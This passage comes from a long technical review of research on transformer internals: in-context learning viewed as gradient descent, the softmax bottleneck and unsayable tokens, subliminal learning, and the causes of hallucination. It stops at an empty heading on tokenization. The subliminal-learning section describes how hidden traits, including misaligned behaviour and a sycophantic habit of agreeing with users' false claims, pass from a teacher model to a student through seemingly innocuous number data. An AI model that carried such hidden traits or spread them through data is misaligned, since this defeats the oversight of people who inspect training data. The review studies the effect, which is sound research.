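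Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additive changes can take this form if they can choose a different loss for each step. The equivalence also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The equivalence alone is therefore not evidence that a model learns by gradient descent. To support that claim, they rely on a special case with linear attention and on experiments that compare the weight changes with fine-tuning.

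### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a prompt, which the constructions prove. The second is that models pretrained on natural text do so. Shen and colleagues list several assumptions behind the first claim that fail for the second:

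- The small models train on nothing but sequences of examples from the kind of task they will face. A language model trains on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from examples emerges as a by-product.
- The hand-built output matrix contains η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt.
- In the hand-built key and query matrices, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries would be zero at the vector size of LLaMa-7B, an open model from Meta. The real matrices are far less sparse.
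- The construction needs one particular set of weights. During part of the training of GPT-J, another open model, its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing.

The sparsity objection is the weakest because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. The individual matrices could look quite different. Their experiments also show that training can find such weights, at least when models are trained only on regression tasks.

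Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes in LLaMa-7B on four text-classification datasets. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. The ten most probable next tokens under each method overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Putting the examples in the prompt also gave higher accuracy in most settings. On AG News, fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69 per cent.

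This is good evidence against the claim that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' claim, because their gradient step changes a small regression model represented in the activations, not the transformer's own weights. Shen and colleagues tried to account for this with additional tests that fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search every subset of weights for a hidden model.

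Dai and colleagues had earlier supported the fine-tuning claim with measurements inside pretrained models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined their two similarity measures. The first compares the change in attention output from adding examples to the prompt with the change from fine-tuning on them. A score of 1 means both changes point in the same direction. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a standard length before subtracting them, which leaves part of the original output in both differences. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25.

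Without the rescaling, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.09 over five datasets, and so did an untrained copy. The untrained copy can't learn from examples, so this similarity can't be a sign of such learning. The second measure compares the attention logits after prompting with those after fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues changed it to compare how far each method had shifted the logits. On this corrected version, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, though most of that difference came from one dataset.

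Deutch and colleagues also point out that in ordinary fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on gradients from later layers. But when a model processes a prompt, information flows only forwards, so later layers can't affect earlier ones. A modified form of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones raised the first measure's average over six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

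### The order of the examples

A gradient step on a whole batch adds up one term per example, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. In the worked example, 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 equals 6 × 4 + 3 × 2. A causal mask makes no difference in one layer, because the query comes last and can attend to every example.

Pretrained models respond to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMa-7B with eight news examples in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied more across these orders than they did when it was fine-tuned on the examples in the same orders, even with variants of gradient descent that can depend on order.

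In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the order of examples affects accuracy in 15 models, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for using different examples. For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the figures were 2.3 for order and 2.0 for the choice of examples. These effects are much smaller than the swings of tens of points that earlier work found in GPT-3. No order was best in general, since the best one for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another.

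The gradient-descent account can produce order effects if it has more than one layer. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed stacks of linear attention layers with a causal mask. From the second layer on, each example's error depends on a weight estimated only from that example and earlier ones. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), which no single w fits exactly, and keep the query at 3 and the step size at 0.4. Their formula gives these predictions:

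| Layers | (1, 2) first | (2, 3) first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 5.52 | 5.76 |
| Limit with many layers | 4.50 | 6.00 |

The least-squares answer is 4.80. With many layers, the prediction here fits only whichever example comes last in the prompt. If the examples can all attend to one another, the same layers converge on the least-squares answer regardless of the order of the examples.

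Ding and colleagues found that real models, including T5 and PaLM 2, also learned better from examples that could attend to one another. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that models with this kind of attention are also less sensitive to order. Both findings suggest that the causal mask matters, but they aren't specific evidence for gradient descent, because any method that lets later examples use earlier ones, but not the reverse, could show the same pattern. Positional encoding can also cause order effects. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes a proof that a modified transformer treats its inputs the same in any order, which required replacing both the causal mask and the positional encoding.

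## Does the shape of the output layer make some words impossible or let traits leak?

The derivations so far concern attention. Another popular one starts from the model's last matrix, which scores tens of thousands of tokens using a vector of only a few thousand numbers. Some researchers predict from this mismatch that certain tokens can never be a model's first choice. Others use it to explain how a model can learn a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Tokens that can never be the first choice were found in 13 of 150 models, and almost all were junk tokens. The explanation of the owl preference has strong support in one experimental setting, but in the original setting the effect does not seem to depend on the mismatch.

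### The rank limit

The last residual-stream vector, h, has D entries. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has an output vector w of the same length, and the token's logit is the dot product w · h. A probability distribution over V tokens has V − 1 numbers that can vary independently, but the model can vary only the D entries of h. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so at least 46,160 equations restrict the distributions it can produce. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

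Suppose a model has four words and two dimensions, with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). If h is (a, b), the logits are a, b, −a − b and 0. The first three add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher. The fourth word can therefore tie for first place, when h is (0, 0), but it can never win. After softmax, the four probabilities always satisfy

p₄³ = p₁ p₂ p₃

A distribution that gives the fourth word 0.7 and the others 0.1 each breaks this equation, so no h can produce it.

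The fourth word never has the highest logit because its vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Its vector is therefore a weighted average of theirs, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. "Unsayable" is a slight exaggeration, because although a system that always picks the top token will never output the fourth word, one that samples tokens will output it up to a quarter of the time.

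The rank limit alone doesn't prevent any word from winning. If the fourth vector moves to (1, −1), every word can win. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the correct top token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. A bias, a constant added to one word's logit, can also let a word win when it otherwise couldn't. Whether a real model has words that can never win therefore depends on where training has put its vectors.

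### The search for unsayable words

Demeter and colleagues made the prediction in 2020 and found signs of the effect in small language models, though it began to fade at 200 dimensions. Their test was approximate and ignored biases. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced it with an exact one. A word is the top prediction only if its logit exceeds every other word's, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in h. Linear programming can find an h that satisfies them all or prove that none exists. Grivas and colleagues limited the entries of h to between −100 and 100, since real activations aren't arbitrarily large.

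The exact test was too slow to run on every word, so a quicker search ran first. It started with h equal to the tested word's output vector. Whenever another word scored higher, the search reflected h across the boundary where the two words tie, for up to 2,500 steps. Only words that never scored highest during the search went on to the exact test.

They searched seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 143 translation models. None of the language models had an unsayable token, but thirteen of the translation models did, all from one family with 512 dimensions. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and many of the rest were garbled strings. Only two were word stems. One was "erecti", which came mostly from misspellings and rare medical terms, and the other was a capitalised form of the Russian for "preliminary". The models could spell the same words with other tokens.

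A rough calculation shows why words that can never score highest are rare. If every output vector has D random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and the hidden state h equals one word's vector, that word scores about D, while the other scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √D. The highest of V such scores is about √(2D ln V), so the chosen word usually scores highest once D exceeds 2 ln V, which is about 18 for 10,000 words. Grivas and colleagues simulated 10,000 random vectors and expected no unsayable words beyond about 30 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in real models.

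But trained vectors aren't random. Grivas and colleagues found that rare tokens were the most likely to be unsayable or hard to prove sayable. The number of dimensions predicted this poorly within the range they tested, since tokens in some small translation models with 256 dimensions were easier to prove sayable than those in larger models with 1,024.

Later checks on GPT models began with "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the models often fail to repeat. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports drawing three million random values of h for GPT-J. 510 tokens never scored highest, including 85 of 133 known glitch tokens. When the output vectors were random, every token scored highest at least 16 times. But 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, also never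 scored highest with GPT-J's own vectors. GPT-J can surely produce most of those, so never scoring highest in random draws shows that a token is hard to reach without proving it impossible.

*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* reports a linear-programming test on GPT-2 that found many unsayable tokens, contradicting Grivas and colleagues, who found none. The post now opens with a notice that a bug in the code changes its conclusions and that probably fewer tokens are unsayable than it reported. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) instead connects glitch tokens to training data. The tokenizer's vocabulary includes them, but they rarely or never appear in the model's training data, which would also explain why their output vectors end up in unusual positions.

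### What the limit costs in training

Even if every word can be the top prediction, the rank limit could still distort the probabilities. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which the limit partly restricted what models could express. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a test of whether the limit explains why a model's predictions differ from the frequencies in real text. The test fitted the best possible logits of the same rank, without requiring a transformer to compute them. These logits could approximate the real frequencies well, and more closely than the transformer's logits did, so something other than the rank limit accounted for much of the mismatch on the text tested.

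Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. The error signal has one entry for each token, but it passes back through the output matrix, which keeps only D dimensions of it. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the part that was lost had 95 to 99 per cent of the length of the whole signal. We can't tell from that figure alone how much useful information the models lost.

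A synthetic language in which each text repeats a single word gives better evidence. Two dimensions are enough to represent this pattern. A transformer with 576 dimensions learned it with a vocabulary of 16,384 words but made mistakes with 32,768, and with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate tried. So a narrow output layer can make a pattern hard to learn even when the model could represent it. The mistakes began somewhere between 28 and 57 words per dimension, whereas GPT-J has about 12 tokens per dimension.

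### Owls in the numbers

Researchers have also used the rank limit to help explain subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025). In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same underlying model, trains on the numbers and comes to prefer owls too. The same method can transmit misaligned behaviour.

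Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) propose in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that the output layer links a teacher model's preference for owls to the numbers it generates. Tens of thousands of output vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so some have to overlap. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher that raises the logit of "owl" also raises that of "087", and 087 appears more often in its numbers. A student trained on those numbers learns to raise the logit of "087", which also raises that of "owl". They call such pairs entangled tokens.

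The rank limit guarantees some overlap but doesn't determine how much. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. Zur and colleagues found their pairs by telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asking for its favourite animal, and looking for the number with the highest probability. The whole network shapes that probability, and they did not find the pairs by comparing output vectors.

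When Zur and colleagues told the model "You love the number 23", the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1 to 90 per cent. This is the most striking evidence, but the prompt passes through every layer, so the link between 23 and cats could again lie anywhere in the model. They also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's training data than in other animals' data. When they stopped the teacher from using any token with a probability below 5 per cent, the success rate of trait transfer for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60 to about 28 per cent. They conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

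### Transfer without entangled tokens

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested the entanglement explanation by training students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait. The students still acquired the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these positions out of training. Entanglement is therefore not necessary for the trait to transfer, although it could still help determine which numbers diverge.

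Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on the residual stream. They averaged the change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations to get a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards the trait. Students picked up almost none of the trait when the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but did pick it up when they added the direction to a teacher with no such prompt. Training also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

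On this account, the same vector makes the model talk about cats when someone asks about animals and slightly shifts its choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. A student that learns the vector in order to reproduce the numbers therefore also starts talking about cats. Another model would represent cats by a different direction, which would explain why transfer works best between copies of one model. The account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned the traits whose vectors could steer the model directly, with a correlation of 0.75.

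A much smaller network shows that traits can leak without any overlap in the output layer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies an image classifier with ten outputs for handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. The two sets of outputs have independent weights, so the signal has to pass through the earlier layers they share. The effect also requires the teacher and student to start from the same random weights.

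### Interventions on Pythia

A different kind of leak does depend on the output layer. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a teacher based on Pythia-410M, a small open model, to favour one token, such as "seven". Madl then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. The student's probability of "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5.

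Madl then edited the student's output vector for the target token to remove whatever it shared with its nearest neighbours, and the token's probability fell below 0.001. An edit of the same size in random directions had no effect, and the edited model could still learn the token from direct training. The edit also shortens the vector, which could itself lower the probability, so Madl ran further tests that did not change the vector. Dropping the 100 nearest neighbours from the training objective cut the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while dropping 100 random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49. Training a student to give the neighbours extra probability, without any biased teacher, raised the target's probability to as much as 0.13.

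These interventions are strong causal evidence, but the setup differs from the owl experiment in several ways:

| | Number sequences | Madl's main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's trait | A preference, usually from a prompt | A high probability for one token |
| Training text | Numbers written by the teacher | Random tokens |
| What the student copies | The numbers themselves | The teacher's probabilities for the next token |
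| What the researchers remove | Everything except numbers | Only the target token |
| Student from another base model | Rarely learns the trait | Learns it about as well |

The removal step probably matters most. The nearest neighbours of "seven" are "eight", "nine" and "six", so the student still learns from words related to the trait, whereas the filter in the owl experiment removes all such words. Copying probabilities matters less, because Madl's student learned almost as much from the teacher's top token alone (0.51 compared with 0.55).

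Madl also tried number sequences, with a favourite digit as the hidden trait. The digit's probability rose to only 0.017, and the edit to the output vector again removed the effect. But a digit's neighbours are mostly other numbers, so this data was related to the trait too. Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause of transferred preferences.

These neighbours more likely overlap because training gives related words similar vectors than because of the rank limit. If a shortage of dimensions were the cause, the leak should shrink in wider models with the same vocabulary, but in the Pythia family it grew with size and was 0.54 at 6.9 billion parameters. Madl also found that a single direction in the network explained almost all of the changes in the tokens' logits, so a steering vector and entangled tokens can be two parts of the same process.

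Other traits transfer without relying on the token's neighbours. Madl trained a Gemma model to agree with users' false claims, then trained a student on its outputs, leaving words of agreement and correction out of the objective. The student still acquired 63 per cent of the teacher's effect, and leaving out those words' neighbours as well reduced this only to 59 per cent. The behaviour remained when Madl combined the student's earlier layers with the original output layer, but almost none of it appeared when the student's output layer was combined with the original earlier layers.

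### A dispute about training settings

Several studies in 2026 disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices whose rank limits how the weights can change. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that transfer was an artefact of LoRA. Transfer also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13 per cent with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9 per cent.

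*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) achieved transfer without LoRA by adding a trained steering vector to the teacher instead of giving it a prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) then corrected the finding about middle ranks. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Penalising large weight changes and using more data also strengthened transfer.

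These results count against any explanation based on the output layer alone. The students started with the same output matrix and trained on the same kind of numbers, yet the effect ranged from almost nothing to 87 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple changes, and that these express the hidden preference more strongly. A single steering vector would be one such change, but their experiments don't test for it.

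Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as a sign that arbitrary details of the weights carry much of the signal, which fits with a shared base model being important for transfer. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions instead of continuing number lists. Feng and colleagues think these answers keep faint traces of the teacher's preference, which human readers and other models can often detect.

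## Why do models state falsehoods?

The best-known toy derivation of hallucination starts from the fact that softmax probabilities add up to one, so a model that lacks the answer must still give its probability to some word. The conclusion that the model will therefore invent an answer doesn't follow, because it can also output "I don't know", and the arithmetic doesn't determine how likely that is. A more serious mathematical account explains why pretraining produces false statements and why later training may fail to remove them, though it doesn't describe what happens inside the model. Experiments on trained models have found features that influence whether a model answers or declines. These features mostly track whether a name is familiar, which doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact it needs.

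### Three cities and a fourth option

Suppose a user asks where an obscure person was born, and the model's logits for Paris, Rome and Cairo are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. If these are the only options, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Only the differences between logits matter, so the model would still name a city, with the same probabilities, if all three logits were much lower by the same amount.

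This describes a classifier with a fixed list of labels quite well. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs and then given a handwritten digit. Its two probabilities still add up to one, and it has no output for "neither".

A language model's vocabulary includes the word "I", which can begin "I don't know". If "I" has a logit of −1, its probability is 0.04 and the model will almost always name a city, but a logit of 3 raises that probability to 0.71. Softmax doesn't determine which logit a real model produces for "I", and training can change that logit. Using four options is a simplification, since "I" can also begin "I think it was Paris".

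Models that all choose words through a softmax behave very differently. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes asking a panel of models about people, many of them obscure. Some models often declined, while others always produced a confident biography. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives another softmax-based explanation, the softmax bottleneck, in which the output layer may be unable to give high probabilities to several equally suitable words. That would matter for a question with many good answers, but it doesn't explain why a model answers when it has no good answer.

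The forced-choice story is right that a model that samples its words will occasionally produce a falsehood, because softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the same observation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and conclude that what matters is how often this happens.

### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer that question by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their Is-It-Valid test, half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are random picks from the set E of plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set.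 Let err_IIV be the share of wrong verdicts and err the probability that the model generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their true total.

The bound follows from counting the two kinds of wrong verdict:

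- **Accepted errors.** Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is no larger than the probability that the model generates one of them.
- **Rejected valid statements.** Their true probability is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to everything it rejects. That consists of the rejected errors plus some valid statements, which together have at most |V|/|E|.

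The two shares add up to 2 err_IIV, because each kind of example makes up half the test. The limits on them add up to err + |V|/|E| + δ.

For birthdays, the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 15 per cent of the cases in the birthday test must therefore state a wrong birthday at least 29 per cent of the time.

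A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise it. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of one-off items in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to claims that weren't in its training data, and the data doesn't show which of those claims are true.

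The exact theorem subtracts several terms from the singleton rate, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent, the bound is negative at 10,000 examples. Assuming perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent at a million examples and 18 per cent at 100 million. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the 2023 version's bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it.

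A model can avoid hallucinating entirely if it is badly calibrated as a model of text. One example is a model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss. Later training does not have this constraint, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

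The proof assumes nothing about attention, layers or even next-word prediction, unlike the function-composition account of hallucination, which depends on the size of an attention layer. It can't identify the component that produced a false birthday or explain why a model declines one question and answers a similar one, but a theorem about error rates doesn't need to. The bound applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text, so changing the architecture doesn't avoid it.

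### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after pretraining to the way people grade models. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

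p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

This shows how a model should behave if it is optimised for such tests, but not how far developers optimise for them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that rewards matter. It reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The experiment supports the proposed remedy more than it supports the claim that benchmarks caused the problem.

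### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked inside the models, using sparse autoencoders to search for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other.

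The features that worked across all four types were in the middle layers. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features less active, as expected from their labels.

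Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the features' directions on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, while strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

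They also found a way the feature could affect the answer. Some attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made the heads attend less to the name even when it was well known.

This is causal evidence, but the intervention was large, with steering vectors about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, where steering along a familiarity direction could raise refusals to 100 per cent for well-known names and lower them to zero for unknown or invented ones. Steering along a separate direction in a later layer reduced refusals without changing familiarity, so recognising a name is only one influence on whether the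 model answers.

A model can also recognize an entity when the fact it has stored about that entity is false. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the tests beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering worked on this false answer too.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a person. In the attribution graph, a group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. The features that activated this group are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining appears to be the default.

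When the team asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". The team then strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When the team weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

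The same pathway can explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, these features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

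Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline to answer, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. The team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

### Can probes detect a coming error?

If a model represents its own uncertainty, a probe should be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that scored 0.73 based on its activity before the answer began. The feature was also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text.

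*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) improved error detection by probing the exact tokens of the answer. The probes generalised only to tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a single internal signal for truth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that some false answers rely on something the model associates with the name in the prompt, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, while others are closer to blind guesses. They distinguished the two by blocking attention from the name and measuring how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the answer relied on such an association.

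In Llama 3 8B, the best probe scored 0.93 at distinguishing blind guesses from correct answers, but only 0.69 at distinguishing association errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether it is right. Sorting the errors by their dependence on attention guarantees some similarity between association errors and correct answers. But interventions on other parts of the network, which played no role in the sorting, also affected both alike.

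A probe that predicts errors may also be detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own representation of the question or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own representation predicted this no better than the other model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies used unrealistic synthetic statements.

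*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.693 from hidden states, compared with 0.578 from the model's output probabilities. A revised version is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the original claim should be treated with caution.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP neurons that predict hallucinations. For each of six models, they trained a classifier on questions that the model answered either correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times, with a penalty that forced the classifier to use few neurons. Each classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used the same number of random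 neurons.

Strengthening these neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, agree with mistaken users and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons promote compliance in general. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, so they were present before the models learned to act as assistants. But simply weakening them was not enough to control hallucination.

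*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models and again found neurons that predicted errors. But in the diagnostic runs on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the set. Resampling the training data produced noticeably different sets. A small set of neurons that predicts errors is therefore not necessarily where hallucination happens.

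Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on trivia in Gemma and by 0.9 on biomedical questions in MedGemma. The neurons could still cause false answers, because the grading counted refusals as wrong, and switching the neurons off could have replaced some falsehoods with refusals without improving the score. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that classifiers transferred poorly between subjects, sometimes performing below chance, whereas Gao and colleagues reported broad transfer. The paper did not test the neurons by switching them off.

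### Where the statistical and circuit accounts differ

The two accounts mostly explain different stages of training. When the Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual conversation format, the model continued with "Pickleball". The statistical account predicts this kind of guess from a model fitted to text. Later training added the default refusal, and the model can hallucinate when a familiar name switches that refusal off.

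The two explanations make different predictions about which facts an assistant will get wrong. For arbitrary facts, the singleton bound depends on how often each fact appears in training, while the refusal pathway depends on how familiar the name is. The singleton bound therefore predicts no difference between two equally rare facts, one about a celebrity and one about a stranger. The circuit findings suggest that an assistant will more often decline the question about the stranger and invent an answer about the celebrity. The Karpathy and Batson prompts fit this prediction, but a proper test would need many pairs of facts matched for frequency.

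The accounts also differ on how many falsehoods better grading could prevent. The argument about incentives takes the model's confidence as given, but a model can learn to abstain only where something inside it distinguishes the questions it will get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions it had answered with blind guesses. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, along with 29.5 per cent of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on association errors instead, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions that led to such errors. More training or a larger model might do better, but a penalty for wrong answers would probably reduce blind guesses more easily than errors about familiar people.

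The circuit findings come mostly from short questions about named people, places and works, and the Claude results come from a handful of prompts. They don't show whether the same pathway operates in the middle of a long biography, where the model has already begun to answer. They also don't cover popular misconceptions, which a model can learn from false statements in its training data. The model can then recall the false answer, with no unfamiliar name or missing fact to make it decline.

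## Does tokenization explain miscounted letters and misordered decimals?

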